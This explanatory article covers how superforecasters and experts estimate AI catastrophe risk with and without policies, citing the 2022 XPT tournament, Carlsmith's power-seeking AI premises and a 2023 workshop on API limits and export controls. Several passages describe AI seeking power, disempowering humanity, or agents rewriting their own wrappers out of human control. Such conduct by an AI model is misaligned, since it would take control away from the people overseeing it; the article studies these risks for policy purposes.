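# How superforecasters and AI experts forecast the effect of policy on AI risk, 2022 to 2026

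## What it means to forecast risk under a policy

Forecasting risk under a policy means estimating the probability of a harm if some law or safeguard is in force. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. These participants also estimated it assuming that AI had enabled a tenth, or half, of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and again with safeguards added. The safeguards required the most advanced AI models to stay proprietary and be protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and required sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

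A minister considering that screening duty needs an estimate of how much it would reduce the danger from epidemics, so that she can compare the benefit with the duty's cost or with other uses of the money. Policy arguments rarely include such an estimate. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that a claim such as "if we take this path, that might happen" is close to unfalsifiable, since "might" can mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building AI forecasts around conditional questions because decision-makers are more likely to use a forecast that shows how the outlook changes under the options they have.

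### Who makes the forecasts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The label comes from a contest that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened in 2011. Five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of online volunteers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and put them on teams together. Some experts whom the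 project consulted expected the superforecasters' accuracy to fall back towards the average, as it would if they had been chosen for a lucky streak, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such fall from one year to the next. The company Good Judgment Inc. now also adds strong performers from its open online tournament to the pool of superforecasters, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

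Forecasting studies recruit domain experts for their knowledge of the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that its respondents are not known to have general forecasting skill and that subject experts have often forecast badly. It says they are still among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they know the technology and have watched it change.

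Who counts as an expert depends on where the organisers recruit. For the epidemic study, FRI approached faculty of leading molecular biology labs, members of an engineering-biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey, Murphy and colleagues listed much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Invitees could recommend others, who had to meet conditions such as a minimum number of academic citations. Murphy and colleagues then weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists, because people who accept an invitation may think differently from people who ignore it. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022, advertised for experts and, according to *What do XPT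 results tell us about biorisk?*, also contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. People who work at existential-risk organisations have probably already decided that the risk is serious, so recruiting there can shift an expert group's forecast.

### Conditional forecasts, baselines and effect sizes

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a stated condition holds, written P(outcome | condition). The forecast is policy-conditional when the condition is that a policy or safeguard is in place. A forecast conditional on a technological development, such as AI systems matching expert virologists on a test, gives no information about any policy. P(catastrophe | licensing) is also separate from P(licensing), the probability that a government will introduce licensing, so a person can think a law would work very well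 and still give it almost no chance of passing.

Both halves of the expression need exact wording. Each study sets its own threshold of deaths or damage for "catastrophe", and "licensing" could cover anything from a registration form to a veto over new models. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, warns in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a loosely worded question can leave 100 people forecasting 100 different things. His example is a question on whether AI will help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. The answer for the early years depended largely on a rule that the institute behind the prize waits two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

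Now take an invented forecaster who thinks about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. She puts the risk at 4% if governments do not license the developers of advanced AI, and at 3% if they do. The 4% is her baseline, the forecast with which she compares the policy-conditional one. The effect size is the difference between them, and there are two ways to state it:

- absolute: 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point
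- relative: 1 ÷ 4 = 25% of the baseline

A drop from 4% to 3% and a drop from 0.04% to 0.03% are both 25% reductions, but the second is a hundred times smaller in absolute terms. The absolute figure is what matters when weighing a policy against its cost. The relative figure is useful for comparing people who disagree about the size of the danger, since someone who puts the risk at 40% and someone who puts it at 0.4% may still agree that licensing would remove a quarter of it.

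Her baseline described a world without licensing. Many surveys instead collect an all-things-considered forecast, which already averages over worlds with and without the policy. If she thinks licensing is as likely as not, her all-things-considered risk is 3.5%, and licensing appears to lower it by only half a point, or 14%. If she thinks licensing is 90% likely, her all-things-considered risk is 3.1% and the apparent reduction shrinks to a tenth of a point, even though she expects licensing to have the same effect in every case.

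An effect size is hard to interpret or quote accurately without a description of its baseline, which can also include an assumption about technology. FRI's participants, for example, had to assume that amateurs could make influenza virus. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) deals with such assumptions by asking respondents to forecast the effect of each of six economic policies twice, once under their own expectations about AI and once assuming rapid progress.

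### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A minister considering a rule wants a causal forecast, which estimates what the rule would change if someone imposed it and altered nothing else. Under the definition in *Causality* (2018), a paper in economic theory, education causes earnings if a policy that altered education and no other variable would alter the distribution of earnings. The conditional forecast P(catastrophe | strict rules) is looser, because it gives the probability of catastrophe across all worlds with strict rules, whatever led to those rules.

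An invented example with 100 equally likely futures shows how much the two can differ. A frightening AI incident happens early in 20 of them, and the other 80 stay calm. Governments mostly act after a scare, so they adopt strict rules in 15 of the 20 futures with an incident and in only 5 of the 80 calm ones. The rules halve the risk of catastrophe in both kinds of future.

| Kind of world | Worlds with rules | Risk with rules | Worlds without rules | Risk without rules |
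|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early incident | 15 | 5% | 5 | 10% |
| Calm | 5 | 1% | 75 | 2% |
| All worlds | 20 | 4% | 80 | 2.5% |

The bottom row is a weighted average. The risk is (15 × 5% + 5 × 1%) ÷ 20 = 4% with rules and (5 × 10% + 75 × 2%) ÷ 80 = 2.5% without them. A forecaster who answers the conditional question correctly must therefore report a higher risk with the rules. The risk is higher because three-quarters of the worlds with rules are incident worlds, which were dangerous to begin with, but a careless reader would conclude that the rules do harm.

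To get the causal answer, keep the mix of worlds at 20 and 80 and change only the rules. If every government adopts them, the risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If none does, it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The rules remove 1.8 points, which is half the risk, as they should. In symbols, with C for catastrophe, R for rules and z for the kind of world:

- conditional: P(C | R) = Σ P(C | R, z) × P(z | R)
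- causal: Σ P(C | R, z) × P(z)

The conditional and causal forecasts differ only in their weights. The conditional forecast weights incident worlds by their share among worlds with rules (75%), while the causal forecast uses their share among all worlds (20%). The causal formula is correct only if z includes everything that affects both the adoption of rules and the risk.

Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, and writers on prediction markets (where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability) have raised it for years. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* imagines a market that gives a one-in-three chance of a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency. In the story, whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea affects both the election and the attack, so the figure can't tell anyone how to vote. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a more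 everyday example, in which a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* explains that such a market provides information about worlds where something happens, but not about the effects of making it happen.

The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If strict rules tend to appear in worlds where governments are competent and on good terms with one another, those worlds may be safer for reasons that have little to do with the rules. In surveys, some respondents give a causal answer to a question such as "how would the risk change if this law were in force?", while others give a conditional one. Unless the instructions specify which is wanted, the group figure combines both kinds of answer.

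One remedy is to condition on more variables, such as the state of the economy, whether an incident has occurred, and who is in office. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasting researchers see a causal forecast as essentially a combination of many conditional forecasts. But ten yes-or-no variables already make 1,024 branches, far more than any human panel will forecast. Researchers have only begun to test whether AI forecasters could do this.

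### Medians, and what they hide

Studies of this kind usually report a group's median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Forecasts of catastrophe are often badly skewed, and a few very high answers can pull the average far above most of the others. If three people say 1%, 4% and 70%, the median is 4%, but the average is 25%, which is far from all three answers. Murphy and colleagues note that the simple median also combines forecasts well in many settings. They use averages instead when people divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians of the separate shares need not add up to 100%.

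Medians behave awkwardly once a study compares two of them. Here are three invented forecasters and a policy:

| Forecaster | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | none |
| B | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| C | 10% | 10% | none |
| Median | 4% | 2% | none |

The median forecast halves under the policy, from 4% to 2%, but the median change is zero because two of the three forecasters think the policy does nothing. B has the middle forecast both times, so the change in the group median reflects only B's view. Averages avoid this problem because the average change always equals the change in the averages (here from 5% to about 4.3%). To report what its typical participant thinks a policy would do, a study has to calculate each person's change first and then take the median of those changes. Readers cannot work out that figure from a publication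 that gives only the two group medians.

### What accuracy scores can and cannot check

The IARPA tournament ranked forecasters by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If a person believes the probability is *q* but reports *f*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)², which is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie part of their participants' pay to such rules.

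A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known. For a forecast about 2100, that is too late to help anyone decide whom to trust, and if the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to score it. Even catastrophe questions with nearer dates reveal little about who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster says 3%, another says 4%, and no catastrophe occurs. Their scores differ trivially, at 0.0009 and 0.0016, and a third person who said 0% without thinking beats them both. Telling 3% from 4% takes hundreds of comparable events, which do not exist for global catastrophes.

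Forecasts that are conditional on a policy are even harder to score. If no government introduces licensing, P(catastrophe | licensing) can't be scored, however near the forecast's date. Prediction markets handle this with refunds. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a trader who pays $0.12 for a conditional contract gets the money back if the condition isn't met. Estimating a policy's effect takes two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it. Only one of those conditions can occur, so at most one of the forecasts can be scored, and the effect size itself never can.

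Forecasts of risk under each policy can still be unreliable when they are used to choose the policy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that no scoring method can be relied on to reward honest forecasts if the action with the best forecast is always chosen. A forecast about a rejected option can't be scored because the option is never tried, so a participant can make that option look worse than they believe it is without being penalized.

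One substitute researchers have proposed is to score forecasters on questions that close soon, then give the accurate forecasters more weight on distant questions. This assumes that the skill carries over. Another is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends. Top forecasters predict one another's judgments and are scored on how close they come. This gives them a reason to think hard about a question that will not resolve in their lifetimes, but the score only measures how well they predict their peers, who may be wrong.

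## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

FRI used reciprocal scoring in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Before then, the available probabilities of human extinction were mostly personal estimates, such as those in *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says that earlier writers used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, which made their numbers impossible to compare. His team spent about six months writing definitions.

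### Participants, stages and payment

The tournament had 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. These figures come from the post on biological risk by FRI and Bridget Williams. The post on the AI results, by FRI and Rose Hadshar, reverses the two numbers, but the full report also counts 80 experts, and Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks to humanity in general. FRI chose the experts from hundreds of applicants after independent analysts had reviewed their publications and work history.

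The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued over the same questions on an online platform and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make a last change.

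Every participant had to forecast the long-run risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. FRI asked for written reasons throughout and collected more than five million words. It asked about catastrophic pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, because discussing them in writing might have given somebody dangerous ideas.

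FRI paid forecasters for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. FRI used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030, so even a superforecaster who thought the danger from AI was negligible had a reason to work out what the experts believed.

### What the two groups forecast

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. These are the final medians for 2100:

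| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Field of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | AI |
| AI-caused extinction | 0.38% | 3% | AI |
| Nuclear-caused extinction | 0.074% | about 0.5% | Nuclear |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |

The 12% and 3% estimates come from about 30 AI specialists, while the 20% and 6% estimates pool experts of every kind, so subtracting one from the other would not give the experts' view of the risks other than AI. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction.

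According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, with extinction forecasts differing by 2.6 points for AI and about 0.4 for nuclear war. But the ratios are similar, as the experts' forecast is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

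The ratio between the two groups' forecasts for AI also depends heavily on the date. The median AI expert gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, a factor of 200. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of about 37, and for 2100 the factor was eight. Much of the gap between these medians therefore reflects disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous enough to cause extinction.

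The way FRI asked its questions may have affected all these percentages. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, which lies between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. When FRI showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it, so the new answers may be no better than the old. By 2024 FRI had not repeated the test on superforecasters or experts, who would probably change their answers less because they have more practice with probabilities or firmer views on the subject.

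Scoring has not settled which group to trust. Superforecasters did better than experts on reciprocal scoring, and in both groups the better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters led because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their lead could come from familiarity rather than better insight into AI. On the short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall.

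### How far discussion moved the forecasts

In the private first stage, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians fell to 0.38% and 3%.

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
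| Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points roughly halved because the experts moved toward the superforecasters, who moved slightly further away. Karger also reports some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but he puts little weight on any of it. The change in the AI figure is significant by a conventional statistical test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they were hardly independent, since participants had spent months on the same teams. He also can't rule out that news about AI safety during those months, rather than other participants' arguments, reassured the experts. FRI had too few early forecasts on the short-run questions to measure convergence.

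Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) reports that FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and that most kept their forecasts. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% over roughly the same period. The XPT medians record what participants believed in 2022 and may not match their current views.

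### Why the groups did not converge

The two groups mostly agreed where they had a base rate, or how often something has happened before. Both put the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For natural epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, Williams reports that the teams usually started from a historical rate that implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups then lowered their forecasts because of modern medicine, the experts to 8% and the superforecasters to 4%. AI has no comparable record, so people could choose their own comparisons. Some superforecasters compared it to the past 75 years of disappointed hopes for AI, or to the internet, which raised economic growth less than its enthusiasts had predicted. The agreement over asteroids is also evidence against the idea that experts inflate every small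 probability. Base rates help explain where the groups disagreed, but they are less helpful in explaining why months of argument made so little difference.

Different expectations about AI progress account for only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, and the groups barely differed on how AI would perform on three standard tests by 2030. They differed sharply on how such systems would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that global output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone who expects society to adopt AI gradually, and to regulate it along the way, has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

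Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had participants try to persuade each other on too many questions, 59 in all. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Participants who commented under FRI's announcement described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous users, hasty notes, and replies that arrived more than a week later, when the recipient had forgotten the question. One commenter puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Williams similarly reports that 7 of the 14 biological-risk experts and 73 of the 89 superforecasters completed the closing survey.

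Low engagement can't fully explain why participants converged so little, because FRI found that even the most active ones rarely changed their minds. In a later FRI study, people who spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk also converged very little.

The claim that FRI recruited unusually worried experts is based on FRI's own survey. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger replies that the most alarmed experts may also have been missing, because they were too busy reducing the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they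 thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may be more worried than superforecasters in general. He adds that the experts' forecasts resemble those in earlier expert surveys, but those surveys may have had the same bias. Recruiting unusually worried experts would explain why their forecasts started high. It would explain why they were reluctant to change those forecasts only if committed people are also harder to persuade, which the XPT did not test.

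Anecdotes from the tournament show participants distrusting the other side's expertise. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning. However, he met only a fraction of the 169 participants, and according to the full report the experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Karger recalls an expert basing a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replying that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Exchanges like that were unproductive, but on other questions he saw people admit they had overlooked a fact and revise their forecasts.

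*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, offers a psychological explanation for why participants who kept exchanging evidence did not change their forecasts as ideal reasoners would have. People may look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong in time to embarrass them. In support of this, the paper reports that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

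Neither finding proves that forecasters were motivated to protect their beliefs. A careful forecaster who expects the danger to arrive late would also make forecasts that look extreme only in the long run. The overestimates are harder to explain without such a motive, but people who mostly talk to others as worried as themselves could make the same mistake.

### No forecast under a policy

The XPT did not ask for any forecast of risk conditional on a policy. Williams lists this as a limitation of the tournament, in which participants gave all-things-considered forecasts, and suggests asking for policy-conditional ones in future. According to Hadshar, the tournament had no conditional questions of any kind on AI-caused extinction. Of the 14 questions on biological risk, the closest to a policy-conditional one is about a new disease surveillance system, but it concerns the system itself, not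 how far it would reduce deaths.

The omission is a little surprising, because *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which Tetlock and others had written in March 2022, says that researchers could have forecasters predict one another's forecasts as a way to score estimates of how much a measure would reduce risk.

A survey after the tournament asked for forecasts conditional on developments in AI, but not on policy. One question asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound economic change. On that assumption, the median risk of extinction by 2100 among the 78 superforecasters who replied was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in the tournament. For AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar interprets the superforecasters' figures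 as a more than fourfold rise.

The wording of the survey question makes that reading doubtful. As she quotes it, the question asks for the probability of human extinction given AGI and does not say that AI must be the cause. The groups' medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%, the same as their medians given AGI. If respondents took the question literally, some or all of the apparent rise may come from including other causes, such as nuclear war.

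### What the gap means for the value of a policy

For a later estimate such as "this measure would halve the risk", the XPT supplies two baselines that are far apart. Suppose a measure halved every forecaster's risk, so that the medians halved too:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% → 0.19% | 3% → 1.5% |
| Reduction | 0.19 points | 1.5 points |
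| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) | 2.13% → 1.07% | 12% → 6% |
| Reduction | 1.07 points | 6 points |

A measure that halved the risk from AI would reduce the chance of extinction about eight times as much on the median AI expert's forecast as on the median superforecaster's, and the chance of a catastrophe nearly six times as much. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe on this definition kills at least 800 million. Halving the risk of one would therefore save about 8.5 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' figures (a reduction of 1.07 percentage points) and 48 million on the experts' (6 points). Removing all danger of extinction from AI would lower the risk by only 0.38 points on the superforecasters' figures, about a quarter of the reduction from halving it on the experts' figures.

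Whether a target is met depends just as much on the baseline. Karger gives the example of a government that wants the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. By the superforecasters' median forecast, it already meets that target, but by the experts' median, it would miss the target even after halving the risk. He advises running any calculation with both groups' forecasts and treating the conclusion as uncertain if it changes. When the economist Matt Clancy estimated whether scientific research does more good than harm, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

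The XPT's baseline forecasts take everything into account, including some regulation. Karger found that people with low forecasts of risk were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use. Such a person may give 0.38% because she expects governments to act, so a policy that seems to barely lower that figure could be responsible for much of her optimism.

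Although the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion if nothing had yet been spent on any of the risks. Karger thinks the two groups might also agree on specific policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, but the XPT included no questions about them.

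### A second baseline from Carlsmith's argument

In 2023 Good Judgment Inc. completed another exercise on AI risk. It asked superforecasters to review a report in which Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had broken the danger from power-seeking AI into six premises and given each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The reviewers first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their last forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, sets their medians beside his own:

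| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some such systems seek power and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
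| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology, since the first three rows multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three rows multiply to 0.5% for them and about 25% for him, so nearly all of their optimism is about what happens after people build AI that is hard to make safe. They thought a very costly failure was quite possible but expected it to stop far short of a takeover.

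A baseline can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. The product of the medians for separate questions need not equal the median for the whole, and people may also fail to adjust each answer for the premises they are supposed to take as given.

The 1% can't be compared directly with the XPT's 0.38%, because the dates differ and an existential catastrophe, unlike extinction, can leave people alive but powerless. A supplementary question allows a somewhat closer comparison. Assuming AGI by 2070, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, while those in the XPT survey gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 on the same assumption.

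Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on forecasts over much longer periods than those for which they had earned the name. He was least inclined to defer on the sixth premise, where the 40% seemed to him largely an ethical judgment about whether the permanent loss of human control to AI would be a catastrophe.

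## The 2023 workshop on compute limits, access restrictions and export controls

In May 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus published forecasts conditional on policy, which the XPT lacked. They came from AI Pathways, a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the workshop's aim as beginning to identify, with numbers, the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

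### How the workshop produced its forecasts

About 20 people took part. Some were professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pro Forecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or AI policy from several organisations. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. These differed in how suddenly AI improved, whether one system or many led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed:

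- **The Pause Perdures:** Laws and social norms hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-4 or slightly above.
- **Gatekeeper:** An international body controls a single, arguably superintelligent system, which helps to stop anyone from building a rival.
- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** Competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
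- **Crash on Takeoff:** A company secretly uses an AI system to help improve itself, humans lose control of the process, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the twenty or so most important, the organisers and experts looked for relevant US policies or agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Some questions asked how likely a policy was with and without an earlier event, such as an AI accident. Others asked for forecasts of a dangerous development if a particular policy were adopted.

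Teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster then answered the questions. Each published figure is the median answer to a question, usually from five or six people. Because Metaculus pooled the Pro Forecasters' answers with the experts', readers cannot tell from the results whether the two groups disagreed as they had in the XPT. On a team with only one Pro Forecaster, the median could reflect the experts' views almost entirely.

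A median of five answers can also shift substantially when one person changes their answer. If the answers are 50%, 60%, 67%, 85% and 95%, changing the 67% to 80% raises the median from 67% to 80%. Aldred advises treating the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

### Self-improving agents with and without restrictions

The largest effects in the policy-conditional forecasts concerned programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. Each consists of a language model and a "wrapper", ordinary code that gives the model a goal, sends it one request after another and carries out the steps it proposes. The wrapper sends these requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Participants considered whether such agents would rewrite their own wrappers, become more capable as a result, and use that added capability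 to improve the wrappers again, which Aldred calls a form of recursive self-improvement.

Participants considered two measures. The first, an API restriction, would stop language models from calling their own APIs. The second, which the workshop called export controls, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above a stated level of power.

| Measures in force | Chance of recursive self-improvement |
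|---|---|
| No API restriction | 90% |
| API restriction | 67% |
| One of the two measures, or neither | 90% |
| Both measures | 60% |

The API restriction lowers the forecast by 23 percentage points, or about a quarter of the baseline. Both measures together lower it by 30 points, or a third. The baselines are unusually clear for a study of this kind, since each describes a world without the restriction or without the pair of measures. The outcome is vaguer because Aldred gives no date for the self-improvement, so nobody can score the 90% even if the policy condition is met. NMorrison's *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023), a public question that Metaculus opened that same month, did have a date. Forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it did not happen. The two figures are compatible, as the public question covered only two months.

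Self-improvement of this sort could lead to a catastrophe but is not one in itself. The participants evidently saw it that way, because they put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at only 2%. That is still high compared with the XPT, in which the median superforecaster gave about the same chance for the whole period to 2100.

Aldred does not estimate how much either measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the medians allow a rough calculation. It assumes that the 90% and 67% refer to self-improvement by 2030, and that every AI catastrophe by then results from self-improvement. With self-improvement about 88% likely overall and catastrophe 2% likely, one case of self-improvement in 44 would end in catastrophe. An API restriction that made self-improvement 23 points less likely would then lower the risk of catastrophe by about half a point, from 2% to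 1.5%. The reduction would be smaller if some catastrophes happened in other ways, unless the restriction also helped to prevent those.

### What the medians imply about each measure

The 88% is also a calculation from the workshop's medians, not a published forecast. Participants gave an API restriction a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, so the overall probability of self-improvement is a weighted average:

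0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88%

If campaigners could raise the likelihood of the restriction to 50%, the same calculation would put the probability of self-improvement at 78.5%, about 10 points lower. Aldred concludes that making an API restriction more likely is "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone worried about self-improving agents. But raising its likelihood from 7% to 17% would lower the probability of self-improvement by only 2.3 points.

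Even the 10-point figure may overstate the effect of API restrictions, because it depends on what else governments do. Participants gave a 5% chance of both API restrictions and export controls by 2027. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 7 have an API restriction and 5 of those also have export controls, which leaves 2 with the API restriction alone. Self-improvement occurs in 67% of the 7, or 4.69 futures, and in 60% of the 5, or 3 futures. The other 1.69 must be among the 2 futures with an API restriction alone, so the chance of self-improvement in those is 1.69 ÷ 2, or about 85%.

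On these figures, an API restriction alone lowers the chance of self-improvement by about 5 points, and adding export controls lowers it by about 25 more. Most of the 23-point effect comes from futures with both measures in force. Raising the likelihood of an API restriction from 7% to 50% without any more export controls would reduce the overall chance of self-improvement by about 2 points instead of 10.

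The measures plausibly work better together because a company that offers a model over the internet can block an agent's requests, but it cannot block someone who runs a downloaded open model on their own machines. Aldred also recommends making export controls more likely, but there is no published figure for what they would achieve without an API restriction.

The 85% is fragile, however, since it comes from the small difference between two small probabilities. Changing any one of the medians slightly has a large effect:

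| Change to one median | Implied chance of self-improvement with an API restriction alone |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% |
| Both measures 4% likely instead of 5% | 76% |
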